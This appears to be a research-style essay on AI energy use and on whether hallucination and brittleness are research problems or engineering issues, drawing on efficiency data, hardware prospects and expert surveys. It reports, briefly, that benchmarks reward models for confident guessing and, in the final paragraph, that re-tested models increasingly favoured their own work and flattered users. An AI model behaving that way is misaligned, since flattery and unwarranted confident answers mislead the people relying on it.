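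The fall in operational emissions depends on the accounting method. In 2024, the grids supplying Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but Elsworth and colleagues explain that Google bought enough clean energy to report 94 grams. Their median prompt used 0.24 Wh of electricity, which comes to 0.083 grams of carbon dioxide at the grid average and 0.023 grams at the reported rate. The lower figure includes credit for power plants that Google helps to finance, which is reasonable, but those plants may not generate electricity when or where the data centres use it.

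The water figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers cooling at the data centre but not the water used by power stations. Air cooling saves water but often uses more electricity, so an operator can cut its use of one by using more of the other. The site's location also matters, because a litre evaporated in a desert does more harm than one evaporated in a rainy region.

### Efficiency against growth

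If the energy per token falls tenfold while the number of tokens rises thirtyfold, total electricity use triples.

Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported that the number of tokens Google processed each month rose 49-fold over the same year, from 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion. If the energy per token had also fallen 33-fold, total energy use would have risen by about half. This estimate is rough because the median leaves out the effect of very long answers, and the token counts cover all of Google's products and its business customers, not just the Gemini app.

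The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token counts mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage. This limitation matters less for estimating electricity demand, because computing uses electricity, though cached tokens use less.

By May 2026 Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier. It has not published a matching figure for efficiency. Its data centres used 42 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 38.4%, according to S&P Global (2026). Electricity use grew far less than the number of tokens, partly because of efficiency and partly because much of Google's electricity goes to other services.

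A 33-fold gain is unlikely to recur every year. The IEA states that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the steadier trends it cites are slower. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year, and leading chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year. Together, these trends improve efficiency a little under fourfold a year. Any further gain has to come from measures such as keeping machines busier, which stops helping once they are fully used. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, which also averages a little under threefold a year. If efficiency improved fourfold a year and the number of tokens grew sevenfold, electricity use would rise by 75% a year.

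### Does efficiency cause the growth?

When something becomes cheaper to run, people use it more, which can cancel some of the energy saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) defines it as the percentage of the expected saving that is not achieved. If an improvement should save 100 units of energy but saves only 62, the rebound is 38%, which is close to the paper's long-run estimate for oil in the United States. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises. This outcome is often called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for British coal in 1865.

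Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the cost per token falls by a factor k and use rises by k to the power e, then

new total ÷ old total = k^(e − 1)

The exponent e is the elasticity of demand. At e = 1, total electricity demand stays the same. With k = 10, use rises thirtyfold if e is about 1.5.

Evidence is mixed on how strongly demand for AI grows as models become cheaper and more efficient. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter service, found that overall demand responded little to price, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding that its electricity use for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new applications. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues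 that earlier efficiency gains reduced energy use because demand was finite, whereas demand for reasoning has no natural saturation point.

Growth in use after an efficiency gain does not prove rebound. Token use also rises because models have become better at programming and more people have heard of them, and much of this growth would have happened at the old prices. Efficiency gains can also offset most of the growth in demand. Between 2015 and 2022, data centres' workload rose 340% while their energy use rose only 20–70%, according to figures quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), so their energy use per unit of work fell by more than 60%.

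For the next few years, a shortage of chips may affect electricity use more than the elasticity of demand for tokens does. If developers can sell everything their chips produce, they will run every chip they can get, and a more efficient model will produce more tokens from nearly the same amount of electricity. Once chip supply catches up with demand, the same improvement could reduce the number of chips that companies buy.

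### What physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The earlier calculation for GPT-4o gave 15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about five billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, it still uses about five million times the minimum for that many bits.

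Engineers can't close most of that gap with ordinary chips. A bit stored with so little energy would flip at random from heat, and the wires between transistors also take energy to charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than they were then. If efficiency improved by 35% a year, that would take about 18 years. In theory, a computer that never erases anything could avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a competitive one.

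The energy used to move data is a more pressing problem than the energy used to erase it. On chips of the early 2010s, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules, while fetching one from main memory took about 640, or 20 per bit. Modern AI chips keep their memory beside the processor, which reduces the energy to roughly 4 picojoules per bit. A model with 100 billion active parameters of 8 bits each still needs about 3.2 joules to fetch them all once, while the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.14 joules on an H100 at full speed. Batching 100 users' answers cuts the energy for fetching parameters to about 0.03 joules per token, but it doesn't reduce the energy for reading the cache of earlier text, because each user has a different one.

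People often compare language models with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The brain shows that a very capable system can physically run on little power, but the comparison is hard to turn into a single ratio because the result depends on the task. A person who takes 15 minutes to write 375 words uses 5 Wh in the brain alone, more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for a GPT-4o answer of that length. For programming, the brain uses less energy than the model. Luo and colleagues' agent used enough energy per task to run a brain for 41 hours, and a skilled programmer would finish most tasks of that kind within an hour.

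Operations per joule are also hard to compare. In a 2020 survey of methods for estimating how much computation would match the brain, Joseph Carlsmith found that most gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. That range would make the brain 8 to 75,000 times as efficient as the chip in the GPT-4o calculation. The energy used for learning is hard to compare too. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 22 gigawatt-hours of chip energy, as much as 6,000 brains use in 20 years, but copies of the trained model can serve millions of people.

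### Hardware that avoids moving data

In-memory computing does a neural network's multiplications and additions where the parameters are stored, so it doesn't need to fetch them. In an analogue version, each parameter is stored as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, and each input is applied as a voltage. The current through the device is the product of the voltage and the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million parameters on five such chips almost as accurately as ordinary software. The chips reached 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, about nine times an H100's rated figure, though at lower precision. Analogue values drift and pick up noise, and the network was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

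IBM's NorthPole chip does its arithmetic digitally but places all its memory among the processing units. In a 2024 test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, it was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the graphics chip with the next-fastest response. Graphics chips are less energy-efficient when they must respond quickly, because they can't process requests in large batches. NorthPole's advantage would therefore be smaller in a busy chatbot service, where large batches are practical. Each NorthPole chip also has only 224 megabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would need more than 2,000 chips.

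Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons that stay quiet until they have a signal to send, so inactive parts use little energy. Intel's Hala Point, built in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. These neurons are far simpler than biological ones, so the machine does not necessarily have the ability of a small brain. In an early test on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters using about half the energy that comparable models used on a small graphics chip. This saving is useful but much smaller than the brain's efficiency might suggest.

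Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise, which other chips suppress, to draw samples from a probability distribution. The company Normal Computing has built a device with eight coupled circuits that can invert small matrices. In 2025 another company, Extropic, projected that its design could generate tiny pictures of clothes with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. This number comes from a model of hardware that did not yet exist at that scale, and it is not evidence that such a machine could run a chatbot.

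Less radical changes are closer to use. The IEA reports that manufacturers have begun making switches that connect racks of AI chips with light instead of electrical signals, and it expects optical links between individual chips from about 2027 or 2028. Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the distance data travels, but it makes the chip harder to cool.

A more efficient AI chip directly reduces only the chip's own share of the energy used. If the AI chips in Google's measurement used no energy and everything else stayed the same, the energy per prompt would fall only from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh. Cooling would also use less energy because the chips would produce less heat, but ordinary processors and memory would need their own improvements.

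### Is AI's energy use modest, or repaid?

This electricity use is modest on a world scale so far. The IEA forecasts that data centres of all kinds will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Heating, transport and industry are larger targets for cutting emissions quickly.

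AI uses 0.5% of the world's electricity, but demand can be a serious problem where data centres cluster. They already use 20–30% of the electricity in some of these regions, and a grid operator may have only two years to supply a new site. Smith and colleagues forecast that data centres will cause a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

The argument that AI will offset its own energy use depends on savings elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But the estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to adoption, the largest of which is a lack of digital skills. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world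 energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole saving.

The savings also come mostly from other kinds of AI. Brandt reports that nine Google products helped others avoid an estimated 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times Google's own emissions as it counts them for its climate goals. The nine include thermostats, route suggestions in Google Maps and tools for siting solar panels. None is a chatbot, and such software may need very little computing. Its savings could continue even if nobody built another data centre for language models, so they do little to justify the electricity those models use. Language models could be credited only with savings they produce themselves, for instance by helping engineers design better batteries, and nobody has yet measured such savings on a large scale.

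## Whether these are research problems or engineering details

### How far to trust expert opinion

Measurements show what models do now, but not whether ordinary development will remove their remaining shortcomings. Surveys of researchers try to answer that question, but they are weaker evidence than measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why. AI optimists may be more likely to work in the field, and so to be surveyed. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is much the same thing, the date moved to 2116.

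Some forecasts can already be checked against events. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts on LEAP, a panel it surveys regularly, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median answer in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was a 10% chance by 2027. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026.

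Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this alone doesn't show that the panel judged badly. The experts' written reasons are easier to check. Doubters pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, on which GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) quotes one mathematician who wrote that AI's new results "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". That was a fair description in 2025, but it doesn't fit the unit distance result of May 2026. An expert's reasons are often more useful than the percentage given with them, because later results can show that the reasons were wrong.

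### The AAAI survey

The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

Around 60% disagreed that researchers would soon solve either factuality or trustworthiness. The report sums this up as "most scientists are pessimistic", which is too strong. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on (55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so those who answered on factuality may not be typical even of the 475 respondents. And 59% agreed that trustworthiness is ill-defined as currently formulated, which makes it hard to know what would count as solving it. Some respondents suggested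 working on risk and mitigation instead of "solving" either problem.

The survey also asked which kinds of research would improve factuality. New neural-network architectures, or basic model designs, came first, with 73% calling them important or very important. External fact-checking tools followed with 70%. Designing a new architecture is basic research, while engineers can add a fact-checking tool to a harness. At least 43% of respondents must have rated both as important, so the survey does not show researchers split between the two.

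Journalists mostly reported a different result. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing systems would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. We can infer little about hallucination or brittleness from this result, because a researcher can expect larger models to invent fewer references and still doubt that scaling will produce AGI.

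The survey is also old for this field. The report's chapter on factuality cites SimpleQA, on which the best models of December 2024 answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Within a year, a model with web search had almost reached the test's ceiling. In *AAAI presidential panel*, which introduced a follow-up discussion in July 2026, Smith (2026) still described preventing false outputs as AI's toughest problem. Two of the three speakers had worked on the original report, so the discussion is not an independent sample of opinion.

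### What forecasters expect by 2030

LEAP's experts predicted what share of their own panel would call each of several weaknesses a "serious cognitive limitation" of the best AI systems at the end of 2030:

| Weakness | Median prediction | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
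| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Metacognition here means knowing what one does and does not know. The 35% for hallucination means that the typical expert expects about a third of colleagues to say hallucination will still be serious, not that there is a 35% chance it will be. Even the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a report because of an error with this type of question, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

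Experts who think hallucination will fade also expect models to remain poor at detecting gaps in their own knowledge. These predictions seem to conflict, because a model that can't detect such a gap will guess. They are consistent if search and checking tools catch most of the guesses before a user sees them.

In a newer round, from April and May 2026, the same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly every task in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

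Experts in the round also forecast the length of software task that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Experts have tended to be too cautious about tasks like these, which a program can check, but they may not be too cautious about hallucination.

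### The case for scale and better software

Many people in the industry believe known methods will be enough. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% across ten equally weighted kinds of ability. It judged that the remaining gaps "ultimately appear tractable". One LEAP expert wrote that reasoning and memory "can be improved with more computing power, more parameters, and more data". Another expected retrieval, tools and automatic checkers to reduce hallucination enough that only a minority would still call it serious.

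The results of 2026 are the best argument that these are engineering details. Brittleness on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a deep flaw in March, but had nearly disappeared by September. Models also improved quickly at freelance projects. Anyone who had called either weakness permanent would have been wrong within about a year.

The companies also have a financial interest in the claim. In February 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems "that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Fortune (2025) noted that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power supplies.

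One version of the argument does not depend on better models at all. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) looks for reliability in the harness, by splitting a job into small steps and looking for consensus on each. To see why this could work, suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability p, and the harness runs the step five times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

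10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 5%, this comes to about 0.12%, a fortyfold improvement. But the vote, like Farquhar and colleagues' check for disagreement, cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time. Voting also takes five times the computation, so it improves accuracy but uses more energy.

Even some experts who expect scaling to be enough see unfinished work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly chose such experts to interview for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. The report lists reliability and adaptability, meaning learning on the job, among the remaining limitations. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible unless models could keep learning after release, and AISI doubts that current systems have any natural way to do so by themselves.

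### The case for changing how developers score models

Kalai and colleagues argue that more scale will not stop models from guessing as long as the main benchmarks reward it. Their remedy, which Vempala calls the "open rubric", is a stated penalty for wrong answers. Since the method is already known, hallucination is hardly a research problem by their account. It persists because no developer wants to look worse on a leaderboard by having its model abstain.

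AISI also notes that hallucinations may come from training that encourages confident claims rather than from a lack of ability. Wei and colleagues' training experiments partly support this explanation. So does the steep fall in Google's hallucination rate within about a year, which is too fast for a problem that needs a new theory.

But a penalty does not enable a model to identify which of its answers are wrong, as Jha and colleagues' results for Qwen showed. One LEAP expert said of metacognition, "I don't know how to solve this with RL" (reinforcement learning), and called for fundamental advances. Better scoring can therefore remove guesses about which a model is already somewhat uncertain, but errors it cannot distinguish from knowledge need something else, such as retrieval or a separate checker.

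### The case for a new way of learning

Other researchers think the problem is how models learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left the company, told Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that making models another hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they can do, and that the field would have to return to research after an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. Sutskever later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

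Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, argued at Davos in January 2026 that current systems cannot build a "world model", which would predict what is likely to happen next and connect causes with effects (Fortune, 2026).

François Chollet argues that fixing a model's failure on one prompt does not carry over to similar prompts. The *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes how models fail on variations of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another with no car behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. If the doors are made of glass and the contestant has picked the one with the car, switching is a mistake, but a model that has read the original many times may still recommend it. Chollet writes that developers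 patch such prompts one at a time, that more than 25,000 people work full time on correcting failures, and that even patched prompts fail again after small changes. Gary Marcus made a related argument years earlier in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. One of his examples is an image system that mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough.

Results from 2026 contradict parts of this view. Stronger models now cope with most rewording, and Queen and Zou found that several well-known reasoning failures were gone, so it is no longer generally true that small changes defeat even patched prompts. Claude Opus 5 is a direct counterexample to LeCun's claim about world models. It wrote working simulators of nine ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, and a simulator that predicts the result of each move is a small world model. Sutskever and LeCun both spoke before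 these results. But Chollet's foundation still does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent.

LeCun could fairly answer that biological systems are messier than the games. Gogleva and colleagues found the weakness he describes when the models they tested failed to work out what each possible fault in an organism would have caused. Those models were older, and nobody has published the same test on the leading models of late 2026.

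The argument about scaling is also hard to settle because companies rarely say how much of a new model's improvement came from its size and how much from new training methods. If Astra's gains came mostly from a new method, Sutskever was right that progress needed research, and the laboratories have been doing that research.

### The case for counting energy as well as errors

In *Green AI*, which first appeared in 2019, Roy Schwartz and three colleagues argued that researchers should judge a method by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They contrasted this with "Red AI", which buys better results with more computing. Their rough formula for the cost of a result is

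cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments needed to tune the system. A paper that reports only accuracy leaves out all three. The formula measures the computation used to develop a model, a focus that made sense before hundreds of millions of people used one every day. ARC Prize now applies the same principle to inference by publishing the cost of each run beside the score, and Yang and Armour do so by measuring the energy per correct answer.

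Advocates of this view can accept the same methods for fixing hallucination as everyone else and still disagree about what counts as a fix. If a model halves its errors by writing ten times as many reasoning tokens, it has improved by the usual measure but may have gotten worse by theirs.

Access for poorer countries is another reason to work on energy cost. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 64% of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought poorer countries would need less resource-hungry AI to benefit meaningfully from it. These experts know more about politics than about chips, so their answer is evidence that such AI is needed, but not that it can be built.

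LEAP's experts doubted that efficiency would hold down total demand. Their median forecast was that AI will use 7% of American electricity in 2030, close to the 6.5% implied by Smith and colleagues' main forecast. Those who forecast a higher share wrote that better chips would lead to more computing.

### What would change their minds

Much of the disagreement is about whether a fix also works in cases the developer did not foresee. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will be a useful test. If ordinary successors of today's models master it within months, people who call for a new way of learning will lose another of their best examples. If scores stay low for two or three years despite larger models and good harnesses, those who trust in scale should reconsider. A quick success would be much weaker evidence if it followed heavy training on similar tasks, and outsiders might not be able to tell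 whether it had.

The most informative experiment on hallucination would be to penalize false answers in the main benchmarks and measure the effect on correct answers. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including the hallucination rate in its ranking. If false answers fall across all developers' models while accuracy holds, Kalai and colleagues were right that incentives were the obstacle. If models give fewer false answers only by declining many questions they could have answered correctly, the obstacle is that they can't reliably predict which of their answers are correct, which would look more like a research problem.

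Some people want more than a low error rate. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy think tank, objects that complex models come with no guarantees about their performance, and concludes that nobody can trust them without supervision where a failure would cause harm. A benchmark score can't answer this objection, because a benchmark tests only a sample of questions and can't guarantee performance on the rest. Formal methods can provide guarantees within limits. Amazon already sells a service that checks a model's answers against written rules, as AAAI describes. It could stop a chatbot from misstating an airline's refund policy if somebody has written the policy as rules, but nobody can write rules for everything a general assistant might discuss.

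How much of this is research rather than engineering therefore depends on how the model is used. For holiday planning, an error rate that falls every year is an engineering success. Certifying a system for a hospital requires a bound on its errors, and present methods don't provide one for open-ended answers, so that use still needs research.

### Do the three shortcomings share a cause?

Critics often list hallucination, brittleness and energy use together, which suggests a common cause. The likeliest is inefficient learning from data. Models need far more examples than people do to learn a rule. A model that learned as people do might handle unfamiliar problems better and take far less electricity to train. It might also remember a fact it had read only once, such as who wrote a rarely cited paper. One LEAP expert called the limitations of current models "intrinsically interlinked" and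 concluded that only new architectures would remove them.

The argument is strongest for brittleness and weakest for energy. On the figures Smith and colleagues use, training will take only about 20% of the electricity used by American AI servers in 2030. A better learning method that cut training energy by 90% and changed nothing else would save 18% of the total. Most of the energy goes into answering, and more efficient learning would reduce that share only if it also led to smaller models or shorter answers.

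The explanation accounts for some hallucinations but not others. A model cannot infer a stranger's birthday that never appeared in its training data, however quickly it learns, so it has to detect that it lacks the information.

That suggests a second possible explanation, poor metacognition. A model that could judge its own knowledge would abstain on the birthday question. It would notice when a familiar puzzle had changed or a problem had an impossible premise, and it would not use thousands of tokens on a simple sum. Poor metacognition explains more of the evidence than inefficient learning does, but it doesn't explain the energy that chips use to move data.

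The three shortcomings have not improved together, as they should have if they had one cause. GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3 but still guessed often on AA-Omniscience. Google had cut its energy per prompt steeply months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, which guessed even more. A shared cause could still contribute to all three, but other causes must be large enough to affect each one separately.

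A more practical reason to study hallucination, brittleness and energy use together is that many remedies for errors consume more energy, so a developer who works on one problem alone may only replace it with another.

### Who pays for the research

Most of the money comes from companies, and most of it goes to scaling models and serving users. Investors have also backed sceptics such as Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but has revealed little about its methods.

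Public programmes are much smaller and tend to take on risks that companies avoid. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £42 million to Scaling Compute, which aims to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began OPTIMA, a $78 million programme on chips that compute inside their memory. The two budgets together are less than a twentieth of what Safe Superintelligence has raised. DARPA also started AI Quantified to look for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. The New Lines Institute finds that such guarantees are missing.

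This division of labour makes some sense. A company that reduces hallucination or its electricity bill earns back what it spent, so it needs no grant to try. It has less reason to pay for a type of chip that may take 15 years to work, or for a theory of when models can be trusted, which would benefit its competitors just as much.

### Does this work crowd out other research?

Some researchers object that the effort spent repairing language models would do more good elsewhere. "They're all digging the same trench," LeCun said of Silicon Valley at Davos. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, thought it misplaced to invest so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* covers the same report, in which respondents complained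 that hype steers research. A LEAP expert feared that people working on language models would be slow to accept that alternatives deserve attention, and that this would delay progress more than the technical difficulties.

The objection has some force for universities, where a student who spends four years on prompts for a model that is soon obsolete could have studied something more durable. It has less force for corporate spending, because investors put hundreds of billions into language models expecting to sell them, and would probably not have given the same sums to symbolic logic or robotics. Research on language models has also been productive, as the mathematical results show.

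The more serious problem may be that some failures of language models crowd out the study of others. Developers hear most about failures that are famous or easy to count, such as invented references and miscounted letters, and these have largely disappeared. In Queen and Zou's re-tests, however, models had become more inclined to favour their own work and to praise whatever the user seemed to like. Users can't check whether praise is deserved as easily as they can check whether a reference exists.
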